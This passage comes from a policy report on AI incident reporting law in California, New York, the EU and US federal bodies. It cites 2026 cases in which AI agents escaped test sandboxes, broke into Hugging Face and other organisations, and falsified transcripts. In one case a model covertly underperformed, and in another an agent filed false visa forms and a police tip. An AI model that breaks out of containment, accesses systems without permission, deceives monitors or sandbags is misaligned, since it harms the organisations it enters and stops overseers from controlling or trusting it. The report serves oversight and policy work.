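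Newsom objected to SB 1047 on other grounds. He said it could have "a chilling effect on the industry" and did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, CBS News reported. The Hugging Face incident weakens the second objection as it applies to incidents, because a rule that depended on where companies deploy their models would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

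### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), OpenAI's global affairs team asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The team also asked for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not bypass the developer's internal controls.

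OpenAI's chief global affairs officer later wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company had also advocated a duty to give affected organisations prompt written notice. The duty would apply when a model under development or evaluation got past another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

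This would have covered the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury or a billion dollars in damage. But the notice would go to the victim, and Lehane does not say that it should also go to the state or the public. In July, Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in. It would have learned from a prompt notice whose agents were responsible, if OpenAI had detected the breach in time. Notice would have been more useful to the companies that Claude entered without their knowledge, though Anthropic did notify them within days of finding the break-ins.

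The proposal covers development and evaluation, so it would not apply to an agent that a customer was using. It also requires that the model got past security controls, which excludes messages on a wiki that anyone can edit. Lehane said that OpenAI supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones to include.

The table applies each definition to five of the year's cases. Apart from California's position on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not rulings.

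| Case | SB 53 as enacted | SB 1047 and original RAISE text | OpenAI's proposed notice to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Probably | Yes |
| Gemini at three companies | No | Arguable | Probably, if the access was material |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | No | Unlikely | No |
| Claude's visa forms and police tip | No | Unlikely | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance | Arguable | Arguable | No |

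California has not adopted the request. In September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors and outside verification, but neither changed the list of reportable incidents. He then issued the executive order, and the resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include expanding safety incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to pass a bill to change the definition.

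California bills usually take effect the following January, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, unless the legislature used an exceptional route such as an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

### How wide should the trigger be?

The main attraction of a narrow trigger is clarity. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died or been injured, and a prosecutor can check. A duty to report anything that "increases risk" would leave companies guessing what counts, and cautious lawyers would either report too much or find reasons to report nothing. SB 53 is only partly clear, though, because its deception category depends on this kind of judgement. Clarity is a reason to base triggers on observable facts, which need not be casualties. It is usually about as easy to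 establish whether an agent entered a system without permission as whether it injured someone.

The volume of reports is a more serious worry. Agents try things that do not work, hit blocked pages and click the wrong buttons all the time. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts found millions with signs of internet access but only four break-ins. If the law required a report whenever a test agent unexpectedly accessed the internet, officials could receive many reports of trivial events. Reports of actual break-ins would be far fewer. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. That exceeds the number of public cases listed earlier, but an office with a few trained staff could read dozens of reports a year.

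The objection about burden mostly concerns small companies. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" protecting established firms, because newer rivals would have to pay for more staff and monitoring. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about burden when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs.

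These costs come mainly from monitoring. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used meaningful amounts of computing power. Reporting a break-in to the state costs very little by comparison once the company has found and investigated it. The 10^26 threshold also excludes most start-ups. A wider reporting duty without new monitoring rules would therefore be hard to oppose on cost alone.

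The case against the present trigger rests on the law's own purpose. The legislature found that timely reports were essential so that authorities could learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Under the present trigger, developers mostly have to report only after a death or injury, so authorities learn of risks that have already caused harm. The findings also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor models after deployment, which may explain why the definition fits test incidents so badly. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that later policy does not have to rely on guesswork. But the most informative events of 2026 fell outside the reporting duty, and the state learned about them largely as everyone else did.

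There are limits to what a wider trigger would have prevented. Google and Anthropic took months to discover their earlier break-ins, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until then. OpenAI did have warnings. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which might have counted as a critical failure of controls under the older definitions. But under California's 15-day deadline, a report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the agents had finished at Hugging Face. Only the late-May sighting of an agent on the internet would have led to a report early enough to matter, and OpenAI could have argued that the sighting was too minor to count.

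A broader reporting requirement could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches its logs finds nothing it must report. SB 53 already creates this incentive, but it matters little while almost nothing is reportable. The incentive not to look is the best argument for OpenAI's idea of requiring developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation, although monitoring is also the expensive part.

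## What an incident report must say, when, and who may read it

Once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer does not have to write much about it. California's reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full, requires four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
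- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* gives an identical list. The list does not include the model's name or the name of anyone the incident harmed.

The US federal rules for lawsuits require a plaintiff to open a case with a "short and plain statement". The statement can be brief because each side can later demand the other's documents. An incident report does not start any such process.

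The fourth item is hard to answer because the statutes do not define internal use. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggested that the phrase might refer to updates or modifications to a model, though most people would not read it that way. A developer whose agent escaped from a contractor's test could reasonably answer yes or no.

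### When the clocks start

California's enacted law requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, although the State Assembly's committee analysis described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The difference matters when a company finds an old break-in in its logs. Anthropic discovered Claude's January break-in in August, so if the law had covered it, the 15 days would have started in August.

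The text leaves some doubt about what the developer must discover before the reporting period begins. Suppose an agent deletes a pharmacy's records on 1 March and the developer notices the next day. On 20 March it learns that a patient took the wrong dose as a result and fell ill. The event arguably became a critical safety incident only when the patient was injured, and the developer did not know about the injury until 20 March. On that reading the report is due on 4 April, 33 days after the developer noticed the deletion.

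New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The clock starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or, in wording restated by the insurance publisher IRMI, when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger matters because a company could otherwise delay the deadline by putting off its determination. Governor Hochul's memo approving the original act described a clock that ran from the determination, according to the passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the final text, the pharmacy report would be due on 23 March, even if the company's lawyers were still debating whether the event qualified.

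Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, the reporting duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. If that is right, Illinois will receive no mandatory incident reports in 2027.

All three states have a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. In California and New York, it starts when the developer learns that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This authority does not have to be the office that receives ordinary reports, and the statutes do not specify the warning's contents.

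This emergency duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If an agent got into a hospital's network and might shut down its ventilators, the event would probably not count as one until a patient was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule therefore mostly covers harm that has started and may get worse, though most people would want the developer to warn someone as soon as the ventilators were at risk.

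### The shortest report that would comply

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet, gets into a warehouse operator's network and starts a conveyor belt. The belt breaks a worker's arm. This report would appear to satisfy California's statute:

> **Date:** 3 March 2027
>
> **Why it qualifies:** Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury
>
> **Description:** During a test, an AI agent entered a warehouse operator's computer systems and started a conveyor belt, which injured a worker.
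>
> **Internal use:** Yes

It runs to about 40 words, and all of them are true. An official who read it would still not know:

- **Cause:** how the agent got out of the test, and whether it knew that the conveyor belt was real.
- **Earlier warnings:** whether a monitor had flagged the agent before, who saw the alert and why the test continued.
- **Other affected systems:** whether the agent entered other companies' networks, and whether customers were using the same model.
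- **The fix:** what the developer changed, and whether anyone has checked that the change works.

Most developers would probably write more than this. An official could also call with questions, but California's reporting section gives the office no express power to demand answers, and the developer can choose whether to amend its report when it learns more. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, a fuller written report on causes follows the first notice.

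The public knows about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in largely because OpenAI chose to publish a long technical report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. It recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with someone following up to make sure they do. That would fill the last gap in the warehouse report. The gap matters because OpenAI's own first fix failed within about a day.

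### How Cruise's crash reports misled regulators

A short report can also mislead by leaving out the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

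Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and to update the report after ten days. Both reports described the collision but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, so uncertainty about the facts does not explain the omission.

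At those meetings, Cruise staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it, and that the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

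In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing its permits almost certainly cost the company far more.

Regulators caught the omission because a video existed, emergency workers had been at the scene, and several agencies were dealing with Cruise at once and could compare what it had told them. Outsiders have less to check after an agent intrusion. The developer holds most of the logs, and the affected company may not have noticed anything, as with the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July. If the warehouse report had left out a second injured worker at another site, the official who received it would have had no obvious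 way to find out.

### The case for keeping reports short

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. Hugging Face disclosed its breach without knowing which model had carried it out. Between July and September, Anthropic revised its description of the damage and its explanation of the models' behaviour. A law that required a full causal account within 72 hours would have led companies to report many wrong conclusions with confidence.

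Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that training by reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo on New York's law). An investigator who takes a model's written reasoning at face value in the first few days may have to retract the findings later.

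Keeping the report short also makes it faster to file. A company can complete a four-item form in an hour, so it has little excuse for missing the deadline. Matias and Zhang similarly want to make reporting less burdensome, because they think New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

Details can also help attackers. A report explaining exactly how an agent broke into a software registry could help others repeat the attack before the registry fixed the weakness. Hackers could steal even a report filed privately with a government office. This risk is a reason to delay some technical details or store them carefully, but a weak reason to leave out whether staff ignored an earlier alert, which would be of little use to a hacker.

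These arguments support a short first report, but they don't support exempting the developer from a second one after it has had a month or two to establish the facts. The laws make the follow-up optional, and a company that has found something embarrassing has good reason not to file it.

### False statements and penalties

The three laws do forbid some misleading statements. According to the law firm Goodwin, California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, and whether it follows its own safety framework. California exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes in an early report.

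The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework. If a developer told the state that its agent had entered one company's network when it had entered five, the statement would be false, but the Attorney General could penalise the developer only by showing that it was materially misleading about one of those subjects. That would be arguable for a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face and difficult for a smaller one. A prosecutor might do better to argue that a report with a large omission is not the report the law requires. The federal law behind Cruise's criminal fine protects federal investigations, so it would not normally apply to a report sent only to a state office.

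Large frontier developers face civil penalties if they fail to report an incident, fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement or violate their own framework. The amount depends on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large.

New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under their acts. A company whose systems an agent had broken into could not sue the developer under either act for failing to file a report, though it might have claims under other laws.

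### Who reads the report

In California, cybersecurity staff are likely to read incident reports first, because the California Department of Technology directs developers to submit them to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services. This arrangement suits a break-in better than a case like GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance, which concerns how a model behaved during research and involved nobody's network.

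The office or the Attorney General may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office may also share reports with other government bodies, and it may consider the same risks but does not have to. It must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act.

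Neither law requires officials to pass a report to the organisation the agent broke into, or to other developers whose tests might have the same flaw. In 2026 four developers had incidents involving the same contractor. A quick warning from a state office after the first incident might have helped the other developers, but only if that incident had been reportable and the office had chosen to warn them.

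The public cannot demand a copy of an incident report under state public-records laws, and New York's exemption also covers copies that its office sends to other government bodies. If California sent a copy to a federal agency, the Freedom of Information Act would apply, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

California could end up receiving no incident reports. Its emergency office may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal standard then also complies with the state's reporting duty, even if that standard doesn't require sending California anything. New York has a similar provision, but the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

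The public will get the anonymised yearly summary. From 2027, California's office must send the legislature and the governor aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works well when there are hundreds of cases, as with road accidents. Since almost none of the known 2026 incidents met California's definition, the first summary may cover very few events or none. If it covered only one or two, officials would have to choose between a summary so vague that readers learned little from it and one that made the company easy to identify.

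New York's first annual report is due a year later, from 1 January 2028, and must cover more. Besides the anonymised incident information, it must include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that the office recommends. For example, the office could use the report to say that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

### Confidential summaries of internal-use risk

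Large frontier developers also send the states confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Unlike incident reports, these summaries describe what might happen, so a company could file one every quarter without mentioning a specific event.

In California, the developer may replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing, according to the statutory text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer in New York must request a different schedule and get the office's agreement.

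These summaries get tighter protection than ordinary incident reports. California's office must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That wording could also cover an incident report if the developer answered yes to the fourth item, the internal-use question, so that answer may affect how many officials see the report.

Goodwin reads California's law as letting developers redact the summaries too, to protect trade secrets or security. New York's redaction clause, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* reproduces it, applies when a developer "publishes documents". Developers send these summaries to the state confidentially rather than publishing them, so on a plain reading the New York office should receive them unredacted.

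The summaries could still be useful after an incident. An official who had read in March that a company considered its test environments secure could compare that with a July report that an agent had escaped from one. In California, the same office receives both documents. But the comparison would be possible only if the company had assessed that risk and the July event was reportable.

### Triage, forms and rules

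In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, Ziosi and colleagues name triage, or sorting reports by urgency, as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so officials there may consider the study's advice.

The study also advises the state to obtain enough information about serious incidents, which officials need to triage reports. From the four required items, an official could tell a death from a case of deception, but could not tell what they would need to know first: whether an agent was still active and whether millions of customers were using the same model.

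Reports from the public need sorting too. Anyone may file one in California or New York, but the office in each state is only required to review reports from developers. A busy office would probably leave the public's reports until last, which would be a mistake because an organisation like Hugging Face would be filing as a member of the public, and affected organisations and outside researchers were the first to notice four of the 13 cases counted earlier. There will be more to sort if the legislature adopts the November recommendations to expand incident reporting, which the Governor of California announced.

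California has set up its confidential portal, but the reporting section of its statute authorises the office to make regulations only on designating federal standards. The office may still be able to ask for more information on the form, because the statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the four items but does not limit it to them. For instance, the office could ask whether the agent was still running, although it is unclear whether the Attorney General could penalise a developer for leaving the answer blank.

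New York can go further, because its office may add reporting requirements by rule. Requiring a second report after 60 days, with causes and fixes, would be a natural use of this power. The office's parent, the Department of Financial Services, already handles reports of cyber incidents from companies it regulates, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a client note from the law firm Cooley.

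The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still small. In September Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Other staff in the department were already working on the law. In October Matias and Zhang wrote that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so New York would have to write much of such a rule from scratch.

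## Other duties to disclose: federal rules, White House demands and the European Union

A developer that doesn't have to report an agent incident under the state frontier AI laws may still have to disclose it under a more general rule. US companies must already tell investors about serious cyber incidents and tell people when their personal data leaks. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human hackers in mind, so the duty usually falls on the organisation whose systems were breached, and the developer whose agent breached them often has no duty to disclose. No broad US requirement makes developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

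### Investors, personal data and critical infrastructure

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It may not unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material. A company that discovered an intrusion on 1 June 2026 and decided on 10 June that it was material would have had until 16 June to disclose it.

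The rule did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private companies in July. It would also have been a poor fit for a listed developer, because it concerns incidents that affect a company's own systems and information. OpenAI's agents did take administrator-level control of one of its internal services, so a listed OpenAI would have had to assess whether that was material to investors, but it could easily have decided that it was not. Google and Meta are listed, but their models broke into other companies' systems, and a small break-in elsewhere is unlikely to be material to businesses of their size.

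Data-breach laws in all 50 states also require private companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. The types differ by state but usually include Social Security numbers and bank details. Some federal statutes add similar duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. Hugging Face would have had to send notices if the private data the agents read included any of the types covered by these laws. Credentials for its internal systems and private code generally would not count. Most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

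These laws also depend on the victim knowing about the breach. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. However strict its state's law is, a company that doesn't know about a breach cannot warn its customers unless the developer tells it first.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its reporting duty takes effect only through a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The act will require covered organisations in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the regime still had no settled definition of a reportable incident in June 2026. Even under a final rule, the victim would file the report. If an agent got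 into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to tell CISA, and its report might not identify the agent's developer.

The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face breach. The entries are interpretations, not rulings.

| Duty | Trigger | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure | A public company decides that a cyber incident is material | No, because it was private | No, because it was private |
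| State breach notices | A breach exposes listed types of personal information | Unlikely, because Hugging Face held the data | Only if the exposed data included a listed type |
| Critical-infrastructure report | A covered organisation suffers a substantial cyber incident | No duty without a final rule | No duty without a final rule |

The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known security weaknesses or making false claims about its safeguards. This gives a developer a reason to describe an incident accurately, but it doesn't set a deadline for describing one.

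Voluntary notice can come late and go to the wrong place. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government. It gave notice by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

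### The White House demand

The federal government had not publicly addressed this gap when the Hugging Face breach happened. In early September, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration's new framework for advanced models gave companies no process for publicly reporting incidents that models caused before release. At the end of that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

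Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other incidents, which the company had discovered in late September. The task force responded the same day with a statement to the whole industry, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", fix the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

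The demand does not appear to have legal force. A federal body normally needs a statute, or a rule made under one, to impose a reporting duty on private companies. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its statement cited no law. The statement did refer to the accord, but Trump has called that agreement "morally binding", which describes a promise rather than a legal obligation. Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

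Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer might well report an incident to avoid such a dispute. But the threat is not tied to any published standard, so a company cannot tell which omissions would lead officials to act, and officials can respond to an unreported incident only if they learn of it some other way.

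The wording is also vague. "Incidents involving their models" could include anything from a break-in to a chatbot's bad medical advice, and "immediately" could run from the event or from its discovery. Those dates can be far apart, as they were for the false homicide tip. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Claude submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened in early October. Anthropic took perhaps a week or two after discovering the tip, but the police counted from its submission and criticised a delay of roughly two months.

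### What has happened since October

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window therefore closes on 12 February 2027. Michael's job is to build a reporting system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

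By mid-November, Michael was still working on the protocols with the companies. The task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on the website of Emergent, a software company. If that account is right, officials were by then encouraging reports that they had called compulsory a month earlier. Such advice gives developers little protection until the agencies adopt it, and it would not bind state attorneys general.

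In early December the accord's six signatories accepted their first deadlines. Each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) all remain voluntary, and none concerns incident reporting. An auditor might find an unreported incident, but nothing in the list requires the auditor to tell the government.

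### The practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The most detailed federal document on agent incidents is also voluntary. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

Hoefer's central term is "control incident", an event in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody instructed and thereby breaches the rules or safeguards its operator uses to confine it to its task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The AI system is the source of the problem, unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. An event does not count if an attacker's hidden instructions were the primary cause of the agent's behaviour.

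OpenAI's agents clearly met this definition when they broke out of their sandbox, before they reached Hugging Face. Hoefer thinks Claude's visa applications look like a control incident too. The break-ins at the contractor Irregular are harder to classify. Testers had told the models to attack a target, and someone had left the internet connection open, so a developer could argue that the models had followed their instructions and compromised no control. That argument would be weaker if a model kept going after seeing evidence that the target was real. A reporting law that copied the definition would need to settle this, because misconfigured tests produced a large share of the year's known incidents.

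The practices ask for much more than California's four-item report. Developers should:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that resist tampering
- reconstruct what the agents did
- analyse root causes and write an after-action report
- strengthen controls before the systems resume operation

The document also sets up channels for sharing information with the three agencies, including about near misses. The restrictions OpenAI added in July failed within about a day, so strengthening controls may achieve little without the root-cause analysis.

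A developer can ignore these practices without penalty. They could still matter legally if a state regulator or Congress adopted their definitions, or if a large developer promised to follow them in its safety framework, which the states can enforce.

### The "sound-the-alarm" bill

A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, whether or not it caused damage, according to Merken and Scarcella. It had not become law when they wrote in mid-September. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts. Three broader bills, which would create a federal AI regulator, were also pending in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

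A duty to report attempts at evasion would let officials hear about the behaviour before a later model succeeds. When an agent tries and fails to switch off the tool that records its actions, California's law requires a report only if the attempt involved deception and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A duty to report attempts at evasion would plausibly cover that case, and it would probably have covered the escape from OpenAI's sandbox.

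It would be less useful for accidents, because an agent that reaches the internet through a connection nobody closed has not obviously tried to evade anyone. The word "evade" also suggests a purpose, which raises the same difficulty as California's deception category. A list of observable acts, such as disabling a monitor or leaving a sandbox, would avoid most of that difficulty.

### The European duty

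European law comes closer than US law to requiring a report of the Hugging Face breach. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

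The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death or serious injury meets the act's threshold, which is far below California's 50 casualties, and the act does not require a loss of control. But a break-in at a software host clearly falls outside three of the four outcomes, and it may fall outside the fourth.

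The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
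| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the US state laws, a developer can stop after its first short report. OpenAI, which has signed the code, identified its own agents on 20 July, so under the code's schedule its initial report was due by 25 July if the breach counted as serious.

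### Did OpenAI have to notify the AI Office?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that it is much less certain whether the law required the report. Read literally, the law probably did not. Of the four outcomes, only serious harm to property might apply, and property here appears to mean physical objects, none of which the agents damaged.

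The case for a duty relies on two other documents, the Commission's guidelines on these models and the code of practice. The guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the code uses similar wording. This wording could cover only attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights. LawAI infers that it also covers attacks by a model, because the guidelines' examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. LawAI adds that the duty is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks, and that EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and context.

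The breach also had to be serious, a word that neither document defines precisely. LawAI points to the scale of the incident (roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 took part in the attack) and to the controls the agents circumvented. Some agents also falsified their transcripts. This matters in California too, because falsifying a transcript looks much more like deception against a developer's monitoring than breaking out of a sandbox does.

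The remaining obstacle is that the act generally covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, but it publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the act, and that a report would then have to cover the research model as well, because omitting it would deprive the AI Office of relevant information.

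This argument is persuasive for a company that has signed the code, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a developer that had not signed could defend the literal reading. The market requirement is a bigger weakness. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it owed no report, and developers do much of their riskiest testing on models they have not released.

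OpenAI's reporting has also been uneven. It did not report the May attack on RubyGems, in which its agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and clearer definitions would remove that excuse.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta report. This suggests the office considers the breach within its powers, although only a court could settle the question. The AI Act allows EU regulators to share what they learn with their US counterparts, so American officials could receive details about the incident that no US law had required OpenAI to give them.

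## Aviation: notification, preserved evidence and an independent board

In US civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the safety rules, certifies aircraft and oversees airlines and manufacturers. A separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents, publishes its findings on their causes and recommends changes. The state AI laws created no equivalent of the NTSB.

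On 5 January 2024 a nearly new Boeing 737-9, operating as Alaska Airlines flight 1282, took off from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people aboard. At about 14,830 feet it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit doorway. The cabin lost pressure, and the pilots flew back to Portland. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

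### Notice without an injury

The airline's first duties came from Part 830 of the federal transportation regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR). An aircraft's operator must notify the nearest NTSB office of any accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. Flight 1282 qualified because the hole in its fuselage was substantial damage, although no one's injuries were serious enough to meet the definition.

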